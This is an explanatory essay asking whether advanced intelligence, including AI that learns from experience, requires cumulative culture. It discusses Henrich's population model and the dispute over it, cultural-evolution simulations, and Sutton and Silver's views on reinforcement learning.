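# Does advanced intelligence need cumulative culture? Humans, other minds, and AI that learns from experience

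## The question and the argument behind it

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that people pass on and improve over generations, until it includes things that no one could have invented alone. GPS is an example. A receiver finds its position by comparing the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. This required rockets, atomic clocks, microchips, a theory of orbits and a correction from Einstein's theory of relativity, each with its own long history. *Cumulative Culture* (Derex, 2026) lists GPS, the smartphone and the standard model of particle physics as achievements beyond any one person.

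Much older technologies fit the definition too. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), the philosopher Neil Levy describes how the Inuit dress for an Arctic winter. They scrape, moisten and stretch caribou skins, then sew them into parkas that hold heat and let moisture out. They wear three layers of stockings, each of a different design, and two kinds of boots. The snow houses of the central Inuit stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, while the walls stayed close enough to freezing that they did not melt. Levy argues that nobody could come up with all of this alone, and that one person may not even be able to learn it all.

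It is an open question whether this dependence on inherited knowledge is a fact about humans or a fact about intelligence. The answer bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because a machine might learn from its own trials and skip the inheritance. It may also bear on morals. Human children take in their culture during many years of dependent learning, a period in which other people feed, protect and teach them before they can support themselves, and they acquire a conscience in the same years. Put together, these observations suggest an argument about advanced minds in general, which can go by the name of the dependence argument:

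1. Advanced technology needs accumulated knowledge.
2. Accumulation needs faithful learning from others.
3. A growing stock of knowledge needs a long period of dependent learning.
4. That period produces moral development: the learner comes to judge by moral norms and to be moved by them.
5. So advanced minds, wherever they come from, would have morals like ours.

### Who holds which part

No author appears to defend all five steps. Rick Searle comes closest in *Would AI and Aliens be moral in a godless universe?* (2015), a post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia. He was responding to *Robust Ethics*, in which the philosopher Erik Wielenberg defends moral truths that do not depend on God. On Searle's account, Wielenberg thinks humans can perceive such truths because human childhood is so long. It required lasting pair bonds and help from adults other than the parents (alloparents), and these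 relationships shaped our moral sense. Searle worried that this might leave humans as the only species in the universe able to perceive moral truth. He then imagined Wielenberg replying that intelligent aliens would probably need a long period of learning as well, since they too would have risen through cultural and technological evolution, "which seems to demand long periods of dependent learning". Together, Wielenberg's view and this imagined reply cover nearly all five steps. But Searle immediately doubted the reply, suggesting that some creature might hand knowledge directly to its offspring and that an AI could share what it had learned with fully grown copies of itself.

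A much older candidate is the American writer John Fiske, who lectured on the subject at Harvard in 1871. In *The Meaning of Infancy*, he argued that as human infancy grew longer, it made people educable and bound parents into permanent families, and that society, accumulated knowledge and morality grew from there. The chapters of *The Destiny of Man* (1884) follow a similar path, from the origin of infancy to the origins of society and morality. Fiske's work contains all the elements, but he was explaining human history. He held that a long infancy made it possible for our ancestors to accumulate knowledge. The dependence argument requires the stronger claim that nobody could accumulate knowledge without one.

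So anyone who wants the full argument has to assemble it. Steps 1 and 2 come from the study of cultural evolution, which distinguishes individual learning, by one's own trial, observation and reasoning, from social learning, from what others do, say or make. Many animals learn socially. In 1993, as Derex recounts, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and two colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" to explain why human traditions had outgrown those of other animals by so much. Tomasello and others also compared the process to a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn forwards but not back. An improvement turns the wheel, and the people who learn the improved version hold it in place, so the next inventor starts from there. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has built a well-known theory of human success on this process.

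The catch holds only if learners copy well enough, which is the point of step 2. Levy reports an experiment that illustrates faithful copying. Experimenters pulled in sweets with a rake held tines down, so many slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees given the rake turned it over and used the flat side, while children tended to copy the bad technique. Levy takes the children's behavior as a sign that copying local ways has generally served people better than working things out afresh, even though it worked badly in this case.

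Researchers dispute step 2. Derex describes the need for high-fidelity transmission, by imitation or teaching, as the long-standing view, then cites experiments in which fairly simple tools improved without it. If a pot's shape shows how it was made, a learner can work out the method from the pot alone. Faithful copying may therefore matter mainly when a learner can't tell from the finished object how it was made. This is true of most advanced technology, so step 2 may still hold there.

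The philosopher Patricia Churchland offers a biological starting point for step 3. In *2016 AAAS Induction* (2020), she writes that a warm-blooded animal has to eat ten times as much, gram for gram, as a cold-blooded one, and that mammals and birds met this need by having fewer offspring that were prodigious learners. The young started life with very immature brains, which could adapt to whatever surroundings they found. This ties learning to immaturity, but it doesn't tie the length of childhood to the size of a culture's stock of knowledge, since the great majority of mammals and birds have no such stock to pass on.

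Step 4 has two versions that are easy to confuse, one of which concerns the individual child. Churchland (2015), in *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values*, bases morality on four brain processes: caring, which emerges in the young as a result of parental care; learning local social practices; recognising what others feel and want; and solving problems in a social setting. Her shorter formula, in The Scientist's *Book Excerpt from Conscience*, is "attachment begets caring, and caring begets morality".

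The other version concerns the species. Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026), in *Social interdependencies*, propose that morality first arose among animals in parental care. They define morality minimally, as a felt obligation to help, and pair it with expectations about how others should behave. A bird that leaves the nest to find food has to stay motivated to return while its chicks are out of sight. Common marmosets, small monkeys that raise their young cooperatively, share food with youngsters who cannot yet get it out of a puzzle and stop sharing the same food when it is easy to reach. Van Schaik and colleagues think the mechanisms behind such care later came to support friendships and group life.

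In this second version, the obligation first appears in the parent, in response to the helpless infant. This difference matters for machines because an engineer could perhaps imitate what Churchland describes in children by giving an AI something like an upbringing, with patient teachers, but that would not give it an ancestry in which offspring died if their parents did not care for them.

Some arguments for step 5 don't depend on childhood. In *Manifest Complexity*, the philosopher Kelly Smith (2014) argues that sociality, reason and culture evolve as a package and bring a shared moral outlook with them. In an 1871 passage that van Schaik and colleagues quote, Darwin expected any animal with marked social instincts to have a moral sense once its intellect came near the human level. The conclusion could therefore be true even if an earlier step is false. The full argument is uncertain because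 it needs every step to hold. If each of steps 1 to 4 had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the steps before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent, before accounting for step 5.

There is also a gap between the last two steps, because a mind could develop morally and still arrive at morals different from ours. Human morals already vary. Most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, according to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but children from different cultures disagree about using force to defend one's honour or on the orders of an authority. "Morals like ours" is therefore most plausible if it means a small core of morals that human societies share.

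### What "necessary" and "advanced" mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "needs" in steps 1 to 3. If step 1 is a claim about what is possible in principle, it covers every mind that could exist, and one coherent exception would refute it. The exception would have to be a solitary mind that lived long enough, or thought fast enough, to do the work of a civilisation alone. Searle's creature, which writes its experience into its DNA, counts against step 3 because it would do without childhood. It does not refute step 1, because its descendants would still accumulate knowledge over generations.

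A more modest claim is that evolved creatures need cumulative culture to reach advanced intelligence, because natural selection does not produce solitary minds that powerful. In the comments under his post, Searle wonders whether evolution has no other route, since none has appeared on Earth. That absence is some evidence for the claim, though it comes from one planet.

The most modest claim is that the first builders of advanced technology, whoever they are, have no predecessors to inherit it from and in practice get there by accumulating knowledge. GPS and the snow house support this claim well. But it doesn't limit what the builders can go on to make. A machine might owe its existence to thousands of years of human culture and still need no culture of its own to learn.

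"Advanced intelligence" is ambiguous as well. It can mean what one mind can do by itself, or what a population can do by pooling and storing the work of many. Levy thinks that human problem-solving, taken one brain at a time, is not much more impressive than that of gorillas or baboons, and that culture accounts for most of our intellectual power. The distinction between individual and collective ability doesn't depend on this comparison. A population can even improve a technology that none of its members understands. Derex describes how this happens when people copy whoever seems most successful, so better versions spread without anyone knowing why they are better.

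Step 1 is most convincing when applied to populations. An AI that beat every human on tests of reasoning would be advanced in the individual sense, but it might still be unable to build a satellite from scratch. The distinction between an individual and a population is also less clear for machines, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and these could arguably count as either one mind or a population.

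### How machines come to know things

The oldest method is to write the knowledge in by hand. A chess programmer might include a rule that a rook is worth five pawns. The machine then applies what a person already knew and could put into words, but much human skill is hard to put into words.

Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, works differently. The model is a network with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Given a stretch of text, usually written by people, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word (strictly the next token, which may be part of a word). The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next word. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. The error is zero if *p* was 1 and, using natural logarithms, about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The procedure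 then adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The model learns that Paris is the capital of France because this helps it predict the text, without anyone entering the fact. Pretraining is thus a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce recorded behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to gain more reward. The goal is usually to maximise the expected value of a sum such as *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designers choose what earns a reward but need not show the system how to earn it. A system that writes software might receive 1 when its program passes a set of tests and 0 when it fails, and training makes attempts like the successful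 ones more likely. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, holds that learning from experience in this broad sense is the route to intelligence.

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the system plays against a copy of itself. A win might count as +1 and a loss as −1. Because the copy improves too, the system keeps playing opponents of roughly its own strength, and it can learn without any records of human games. People still supply the rules and the definition of winning.

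The idea of educating a machine is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) suggested programming a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of programming an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He also distinguished a mind's education from its other experience. He thought rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, because they convey so little information.

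That separation is useful now because people often contrast machines that learn with machines that follow instructions. Searle, for instance, writes of AI that learns through "actual experience rather than programming", a phrase that covers two different cases. Programmers do not write a language model's knowledge into it; the model learns it. But in pretraining it learns from the written record of human culture, which includes many reports of other people's experience but no experience of the model's own. On the definition given earlier, this is social learning, on a scale no human could match. Experiential AI gets its knowledge mainly from acting and observing the results. People may supply little beyond its learning procedure, its reward and the world in which it acts. Developers often combine the two methods, pretraining first and then using reinforcement learning, which can make it hard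 to tell where a particular ability came from.

These cases challenge different steps of the dependence argument. A language model takes in accumulated knowledge without anything much like a childhood, and its developers can copy it as often as they like once training ends. This challenges step 3 but not step 1. An experiential AI that developed advanced technology without starting from any human knowledge would be a counterexample to step 1. The two kinds of AI also differ in their exposure to moral judgements. Human writing is full of them, and a model that predicts it well has to learn how people argue about right and wrong, whether or not those arguments influence how it acts. A system trained only by playing games against itself is not exposed to moral judgements.

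## The case that advanced intelligence needs cumulative culture

The best-known defence of step 1, the claim that advanced technology needs accumulated knowledge, is in *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011). The paper tries to explain how a species of tropical foragers came to occupy a wider range than any other land vertebrate. Boyd and colleagues argue that no one is smart enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat, though they agree that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning and causal reasoning. A common alternative explanation is that people spread so widely because they are cleverer than other animals. Its supporters, including the psychologists Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, think humans evolved an "improvisational intelligence". On this view, people can reason about causes well enough to invent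 a trap or get the poison out of a plant, and they then save one another the trouble by passing on the results.

Part of their evidence comes from stranded explorers. In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Arctic, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. The comparison isn't clean, because Franklin had far more men to feed. Still, his men failed to work out what the Netsilik knew in the roughly two years they had.

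Boyd and colleagues also describe a group that lost skills. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated population in northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fishing spears but couldn't make them. They went without these tools for about forty years, while their numbers fell. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back around 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately. So they had a use for the tools and were able to make them once someone showed them how.

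### Skills with hidden causes

A kayak maker can see whether the kayak floats, but mistakes in other skills are much harder to notice. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (Miu and Morgan, 2020) gives the example of cassava processing, taken from Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Cassava root, one of the main sources of starch in the tropics, contains cyanide. People make it safe by fermenting, drying and cooking it over several days. Badly processed cassava can cause goitre, neurological problems, paralysis and death, but some symptoms appear only after a person has eaten it repeatedly.

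Someone trying to work out alone how to make cassava safe to eat would learn very little from a meal that did no immediate harm. If she fell ill months later, she couldn't tell which step had gone wrong, or even whether cassava was the cause. If the process had ten steps, with ten ways of doing each, trying all ten billion versions at one a week would take nearly 200 million years. Causal reasoning would shorten the search, but she doesn't know about the chemical process that causes the harm. A chemist who could measure cyanide after each step would find the task far easier, but the chemist's instruments and theories are also products of cumulative culture.

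People who follow such practices often don't understand them either. Fijian women avoid certain toxic fish while pregnant or breastfeeding, and Boyd and colleagues report that the women share these taboos but give quite different explanations for them. Cooks in the Americas used chillies in meat dishes, which probably protected people from infections in the food. They had to learn to enjoy a plant whose chemistry evolved to keep mammals away.

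Boyd and colleagues give an example of the success-based copying that Derex describes. An archer notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker and less tapered, and its sinew is plaited differently. The archer copies all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. If many archers do this, the better plait spreads. Small changes are also safer than large ones, because a small random change to a workable bow will improve it about half the time, whereas a bow designed from scratch will probably be poor.

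Accidents also help. In 1824 the Greenlandic hunter Jens Reimer fastened a wooden plate to the stern of his kayak, in imitation of a ship's rudder, to steady it for shooting. It didn't work very well. Younger hunters copied him, made crude rudders and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudders turned out to keep the kayak steady enough to use a gun, and fifty years of small improvements led to the modern keel.

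### Why cheap copying is not enough

Boyd and colleagues argue that copying does not help a population merely because it takes less effort than finding things out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that knowing which food is safe is worth 10 and that finding out for oneself takes effort equivalent to 3, so an individual learner gains 7. When copyists are rare, they gain the full 10, so natural selection favours copying. As copyists multiply, they increasingly copy other copyists, and information passed down a long chain is more likely to be out of date if the environment changes. Copying keeps spreading until its average value falls to 7. Everyone then gains 7, as they did before anyone copied.

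So culture makes a population better adapted only if it also improves what there is to learn. People can improve it by relying on their own observations when the evidence is clear and copying when it isn't, by refining inherited designs, or by choosing successful teachers. Faithful copying alone, whether by people or machines, preserves knowledge without adding to it, so step 2 of the dependence argument also needs a way for knowledge to improve.

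### The collective brain

Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics (LSE) and Henrich extended the theory from survival skills to invention in *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016). They attribute innovation to people learning from one another in societies and networks, which together act as a collective brain, rather than to a talented few. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna said that for an innovator, "it's better to be social rather than smart".

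One argument for this view is that several people have often invented the same thing independently. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) give calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection as examples, and infer that the ingredients were already circulating. They argue that the rate of innovation depends on how many people there are, how well they are connected, how effectively they transmit knowledge and how differently they think. They cite work by Winkler and colleagues on American patents between 1880 and 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, especially where the population was more diverse, and people with the same surname patented more in the more diverse counties. But these people lived in a society that already had advanced technology, so the finding concerns what makes such a society more inventive, not whether it could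 have arisen without culture.

More connection isn't always better, because people who can all see what the others are doing may settle on an early success and stop exploring alternatives. Henrich and Muthukrishna's example is the electric car, which made up over a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900. It largely vanished after Henry Ford introduced the cheaper, longer-range Model T in 1908.

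Henrich and Muthukrishna also think culture makes individuals smarter. People inherit counting systems, fractions, and ideas about what counts as good evidence. If this is right, even the intelligence a person shows on a test is partly a product of cumulative culture, and step 1 would apply to individuals as well as populations.

Natural selection also accumulates improvements, in genes rather than culture. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich concede in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by animals without cultural learning. They claim that culture's advantage is that it works faster.

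### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled mathematically how population size affects culture. He wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania had a much simpler set of tools than their mainland neighbours after rising seas separated them from Australia.

The model describes a population of *N* learners, each with a level of skill at some task, such as making a straight arrow shaft. Every learner in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most fall short, and the most likely result is the expert's level minus α. But the results vary by an amount that depends on β, so a few learners do better than the expert through luck or experiment. Henrich represents these results with a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail at the upper end.

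The change in average skill over one generation has two parts:

- Everyone aims at the best performer instead of an average one. In a Gumbel distribution, the best of *N* people is expected to exceed the average by β ln *N*, so choosing the best raises the target by that much.
- Copying then changes the average by −α + 0.577β. The α is the usual loss. The 0.577β appears because the long upper tail pulls the average above the most likely value.

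Adding the two gives Henrich's result:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill grows only if this is positive, which requires

*N* > exp(α/β − 0.577)

To keep average skill from falling, a population needs about 227 learners if α/β is 6 and about 1,674 if it is 8. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had roughly 800 potential learners for a given skill. A population that size would keep improving at the easier skill but get steadily worse at the harder one, so a technology could disappear without anyone becoming less intelligent. If β is 1 and α is 8, average skill falls by about 0.74 per generation with 800 learners and rises by about 0.87 with 4,000.

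Because the rate of change depends on the logarithm of the population size, *N*, adding people helps only a little. Doubling the population raises the rate by only 0.69β, so better teaching, which lowers α, can help more than adding a great many learners.

The sign of α matters even more. Henrich allows that for simple skills, a learner's own trials may push the most likely result above the expert's level. α would then be negative, and skill would grow even if *N* were 1. He doubts that this happens often with human technology, because within a few generations people have made the improvements that ordinary experience suggests, and only the difficult ones remain. His doubt is about human learners, and if another kind of mind could reliably improve on what it knew by its own trials, the same equation would set no minimum population. The model therefore shows what follows if individuals can't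 make progress alone on difficult skills, but it can't show that every mind would have this limitation.

### The dispute over population size

The model also makes the strong assumptions that everyone can identify the best performer and learn from them, that a single number captures skill, and that all populations have the same mental abilities. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object to several parts of the model. They cite studies suggesting that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where learners copied only their parents, or copied whatever was most common, a larger population brought no increase in skill.

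They also question the link between declining skill and simpler technology. Suppose a community loses some members and its remaining net-fishers catch 90 fish a day instead of 100. Henrich's explanation requires them to switch to an easier method, such as hand lines. But the fishers might instead practise more, trade for food or keep using the nets, since they now have fewer people to feed.

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two linked larger populations to more complex technology. Most of the other six pointed to environmental risk instead. Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the Tasmanian evidence.

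Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best performer a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole change in skill is multiplied by *p*. Progress slows, but the minimum population stays the same for any *p* above zero. They also argued that people commonly learn from their parents first and then from more successful people. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. In response to the six unfavourable studies, they argued that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census of one group may badly underestimate. They added that laboratory experiments support the theory.

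The reply is right about the algebra, but if *p* were 0.05, skill would change at a twentieth of the original rate, and differences in climate or food supply could easily hide the effect of population. The objection to census figures is also fair, but it applies equally to favourable studies that rely on them. On the evidence in this exchange, a large population may help people keep difficult skills, but population size doesn't reliably predict how complex their technology will be.

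Step 1 does not depend on whether population size controls complexity. Vaesen and colleagues doubt that it does, and suggest environmental risk and specialised work as alternatives, but they don't suggest that foragers reinvent their tools in each generation.

### Intelligent agents that rarely innovate

Boyd's and Pinker's camps disagree about how much individual intelligence contributes. Miu and Morgan explored this with a simulation. Each agent put together a ten-step procedure by choosing one of ten numbered options at each step. Most options had a low payoff or none, and a few had a high one. An option also lost part of its payoff if its number differed from the numbers chosen at the two previous steps.

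The size of this penalty set how hard the task was. If an option differed by one from the choice at a single earlier step, the agent kept 98 per cent of the payoff in the easy version, 61 per cent in the moderate version and almost nothing in the hard version.

Miu and Morgan gave the agents different degrees of foresight. Near-sighted agents ignored the effect of a choice on later steps, while the most far-sighted looked two steps ahead and could compare up to 1,000 combinations at once. The first generation learned alone. After that, Miu and Morgan compared three kinds of inheritance:

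- Refinement: an agent copied one predecessor's procedure and used its own reasoning to improve it.
- Recombination: an agent assembled a procedure from several predecessors, favouring those with the highest total payoffs, and did no reasoning of its own.
- Both: an agent recombined first and then refined the result.

They ran each simulation for 60 generations and repeated it 500 times for every combination of settings.

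On easy tasks the three methods gave similar results. On hard tasks the most far-sighted agents did best using recombination alone, scoring 12 per cent higher than equally far-sighted agents that also refined what they inherited. Among agents that both recombined and refined, the most far-sighted beat the near-sighted by 10 per cent on easy tasks and 55 per cent on hard ones. The best populations therefore had a highly intelligent first generation, whose successors recombined its discoveries without refining them.

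Refinement did harm because an agent could tell when a change improved its own procedure, but not when the change would work badly with other agents' procedures. Populations that refined after recombining settled too soon on a single, mediocre solution. Recombination preserved more variety while removing options that worked badly together.

Miu and Morgan acknowledge that their populations typically did only about 10 per cent better than intelligent agents learning alone. The task, unlike human technology, had a fixed maximum score, and clever agents could get close to it straight away, so culture could add little. Population size had only a small effect, and high rates of copying error badly hurt recombination. They also did not test populations that mixed innovators with copyists, which they expect would do best.

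The simulation also differs from the cassava case because even its least intelligent agents could judge payoffs accurately, whereas a person processing cassava may not discover a mistake until much later. It may therefore understate the value of culture when causes are hidden. The simulation is evidence that intelligence and cultural learning work well together and that clever people can do harm by tinkering, but it is weak evidence that advanced intelligence needs culture, because the lone learners did nearly as well.

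### The case applied to AI

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell and two co-authors compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use what others know. On this view, large language models transmit more than they discover, so they are not an exception to the need for culture, even though one model can know more than any person without growing up in a society. Also in 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel drew on Henrich's work to defend the importance of imitation in an interview with Sutton.

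The comparison fits pretraining well, but it is weaker when developers add reinforcement learning, because a model may then find solutions that were not in its training text.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that the main obstacle to progress in AI is shifting from absorbing existing data to generating new data. An algorithm trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. A model also can't simply train on its own output, because this tends to remove rare cases and make the data poorer.

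Reinforcement learning produces fresh data, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say it can stall in two ways. In a small, unchanging world, the system settles into repeating the same actions and stops learning. In a large world, a useful behaviour may be so complicated that the system almost never produces it by chance, so it gets no reward to learn from.

Other agents can help with both problems. In self-play, even a beginner wins some games and gets some reward, and its opponent keeps changing. But in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the range of good strategies shrinks as skill rises, and new experience runs out. Imitation doesn't solve this, because a system can only imitate behaviour already in its data.

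Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues want "compounding innovation", in which each new behaviour creates opportunities for the next. They trace it in nature to competition within populations, to lasting social relationships, and to the formation of larger units that organise their members, such as multicellular organisms and human cultures. They suggest building AI systems with similar interactions.

Most of their evidence is biological, and in 2024 they acknowledged that existing multi-agent systems still did not achieve compounding innovation. They present society as a possible path but do not prove that it is the only one. Their account of how a lone learner stagnates applies most clearly to small, unchanging worlds. A machine that ran its own experiments in chemistry or physics could keep getting unexpected results without help from other agents. The double-slit experiment produced an unexpected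 result from nature, although the people who ran it had inherited a great deal of physics.

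## The case that a learner's own experience is enough

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel published in September 2025, Sutton starts his account of intelligence with animals and adds human culture late. He takes his definition from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton wouldn't call a system without a goal intelligent, however complicated its behavior, because none of its actions is better or worse than any other.

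Sutton pictures a life as one long stream of sensation, action and reward. In his view, intelligence means adjusting actions to get more reward, and knowledge is a set of predictions about that stream, such as what will happen after a given action or which events tend to follow which. A squirrel that expects nuts to fall when it shakes a branch can shake the branch and find out, without a teacher to tell it whether it was right. Sutton treats the choice of reward as arbitrary. A chess program might be rewarded for winning and a squirrel for finding nuts, and he would add some reward for coming to understand one's surroundings.

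Sutton thinks language models start in the wrong place because they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel objected that a model in pretraining does predict what comes next and changes when it is wrong. Sutton replied that the next word is only something the model ought to say, and that a surprising reply from a user doesn't change the model. His point about surprise is stronger than his point about prediction. Much pretraining text reports what happened next, as in accounts of experiments or battles, so a model can't predict it well without learning something about events. But the model can't check those reports against the world, and its weights, the adjustable settings in the network, normally stay fixed once training ends.

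### An agent in four parts

Sutton's design for a learner has four parts. One of his favourite animals, a squirrel trying to get into a bird feeder, can illustrate them:

- Perception turns what the squirrel sees and feels into a sense of its present situation, such as being on a wet branch two metres from the feeder.
- The policy picks an action in that situation, such as jumping.
- The value function produces a number for how well things are going, which rises as the squirrel gets closer to the seed.
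- The transition model predicts what each action would lead to, so the squirrel can compare a jump with a climb before trying either.

The transition model learns from everything the squirrel senses. If the squirrel jumps and misses, it gets no seed, but it learns how far it can jump from a wet branch. This is Sutton's answer to the worry, raised by Turing in 1950 and again by Patel, that rewards carry too little information to teach a mind very much.

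Rewards also tend to come late. A chess player makes dozens of moves before winning or losing, and has to work out which of them mattered. Sutton's solution is temporal-difference learning, in which the learner corrects each prediction using the next one, without waiting for the final result. The basic rule is

*V*(before) ← *V*(before) + η[*r* + γ*V*(after) − *V*(before)]

Here *V* is the value of a position, *r* is any reward received between the two positions, γ is the discount on later rewards, and η is the step size, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

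Suppose a program's value function estimates its chance of winning at chess. There is no reward in the middle of a game, so *r* is 0. Let γ be 1 and η be 0.1. The program's estimate is 0.50 before it captures a rook and 0.80 afterwards, because it has won most of its earlier games when a rook ahead. The term in square brackets is therefore 0.30, which raises the value of the earlier position from 0.50 to 0.53 and makes the policy more likely to choose that capture again. Nobody had to write a rule about what rooks are worth. Sutton thinks people who found companies learn in much the same way, because even if success is ten years away, each sign of progress makes it look more likely and so rewards the steps that led to it.

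Temporal-difference learning works best when there are signs of progress along the way. A person processing cassava has almost none, so the method would have to link an illness to processing done months earlier, despite all the unrelated events in between. It therefore doesn't remove the difficulty with hidden causes that Boyd and Henrich describe, though a machine that could go through far more trials than a person might eventually overcome it.

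### A world too big to teach in advance

Sutton wants a machine to learn throughout its life because of the "big world" hypothesis, which his former student Khurram Javed wrote up as a paper. The two explain it in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. So an agent can only roughly approximate the world, and the most useful approximation is one fitted to the part the agent is in. The agent can't get that approximation in advance because no one knows which part that will be. For example, a new employee has to learn what her particular clients want, however much she knows about clients in general.

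Javed gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where one's limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years some learn to walk again by watching their feet. Their brains replace a sense that had been reliable for decades, and Javed wants machines to be able to do the same.

The hypothesis also explains why Sutton and Javed dislike synthetic data, which developers generate by computer to make up for a shortage of human text. To prepare such data for a drone that steers by echoes, as a bat does, somebody would first have to understand how to fly that way. Javed would let the drone learn this for itself. He accepts simulation if the agent builds the simulator from its own experience and can correct it.

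A very big world also gives learners a reason to share what they find. Javed says no single system could learn everything, so there would always be many systems with different experiences. Such a population would do better if its members could use one another's discoveries, which is close to what Henrich and Muthukrishna say about people.

Sutton's best-known argument against building in human knowledge is his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. It describes how AI researchers repeatedly tried to improve their systems by adding what they knew about chess or language. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually overtook those systems. Sutton thinks language models illustrate both parts of this history. They can use computing power on an enormous scale, but they draw on a finite stock of human writing, and he expects systems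 that learn from experience to overtake them.

Patel asked why developers shouldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle rules this out. He objected that in practice researchers grow attached to the human knowledge and neglect the learning, though he admitted he was speculating about the cause. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about seventy years of history that might not hold for the next seventy. "The Bitter Lesson" is thus advice to people who build AI, and it doesn't establish that a mind could reach advanced technology without inheriting anything. AlphaZero, the cleanest example in its favour, learned board games without human examples, but those games have short, exact rules.

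### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) turned these ideas into a forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver, another of Sutton's former students, led the work on AlphaZero at Google DeepMind. They argue that imitating people can make a machine competent in many fields but probably can't take it much beyond them, because new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from the human record. They expect machines to get most of their future data from their own actions. These agents would learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation, and would act through software and laboratory equipment as well as text. They might also reason in ways that don't resemble human language.

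The most important change concerns rewards. Developers often train language models on the judgements of people who rate an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. In their example, an expert judges a cake recipe by reading it rather than by having someone eat the cake. A system trained on such opinions can't discover a good cake that the experts would have dismissed. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from effects in the world, such as the strength of a material or a student's exam results.

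Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs. Mathematicians had also supplied the formal language and the checker. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that experience can take a system beyond what it inherited from people, but little evidence of what a system could learn without that inheritance.

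Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems, trained in simulators, mastered backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft but didn't go on to handle open-ended problems in the real world. Machines became broadly capable when developers turned to human text. Silver and Sutton believe that new methods can combine that breadth with the older systems' ability to discover things for themselves.

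They argue against relying on inherited knowledge alone because a machine would inherit the errors too. A machine trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these explanations by testing ideas against the world. Silver gives a simpler example in an interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*. He says that a language model in a society that believes the Earth is flat would go on believing this if it couldn't interact with the world, even if it kept improving its own code.

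That is too strong if the society's writings include observations that don't fit its beliefs. Suppose they record that at noon on midsummer's day the sun is directly overhead in one town and 7.2 degrees from overhead in another, 800 kilometres to the north. Either a round Earth with a very distant sun or a flat Earth with the sun about 6,300 kilometres up would explain this. A model could work out both explanations from the text and calculate that in a third town, 4,800 kilometres north of the first, the angle should be 43 degrees if the Earth is round and 37 if it is flat. But if nobody had recorded the angle there, somebody would have to measure it to tell which explanation fits.

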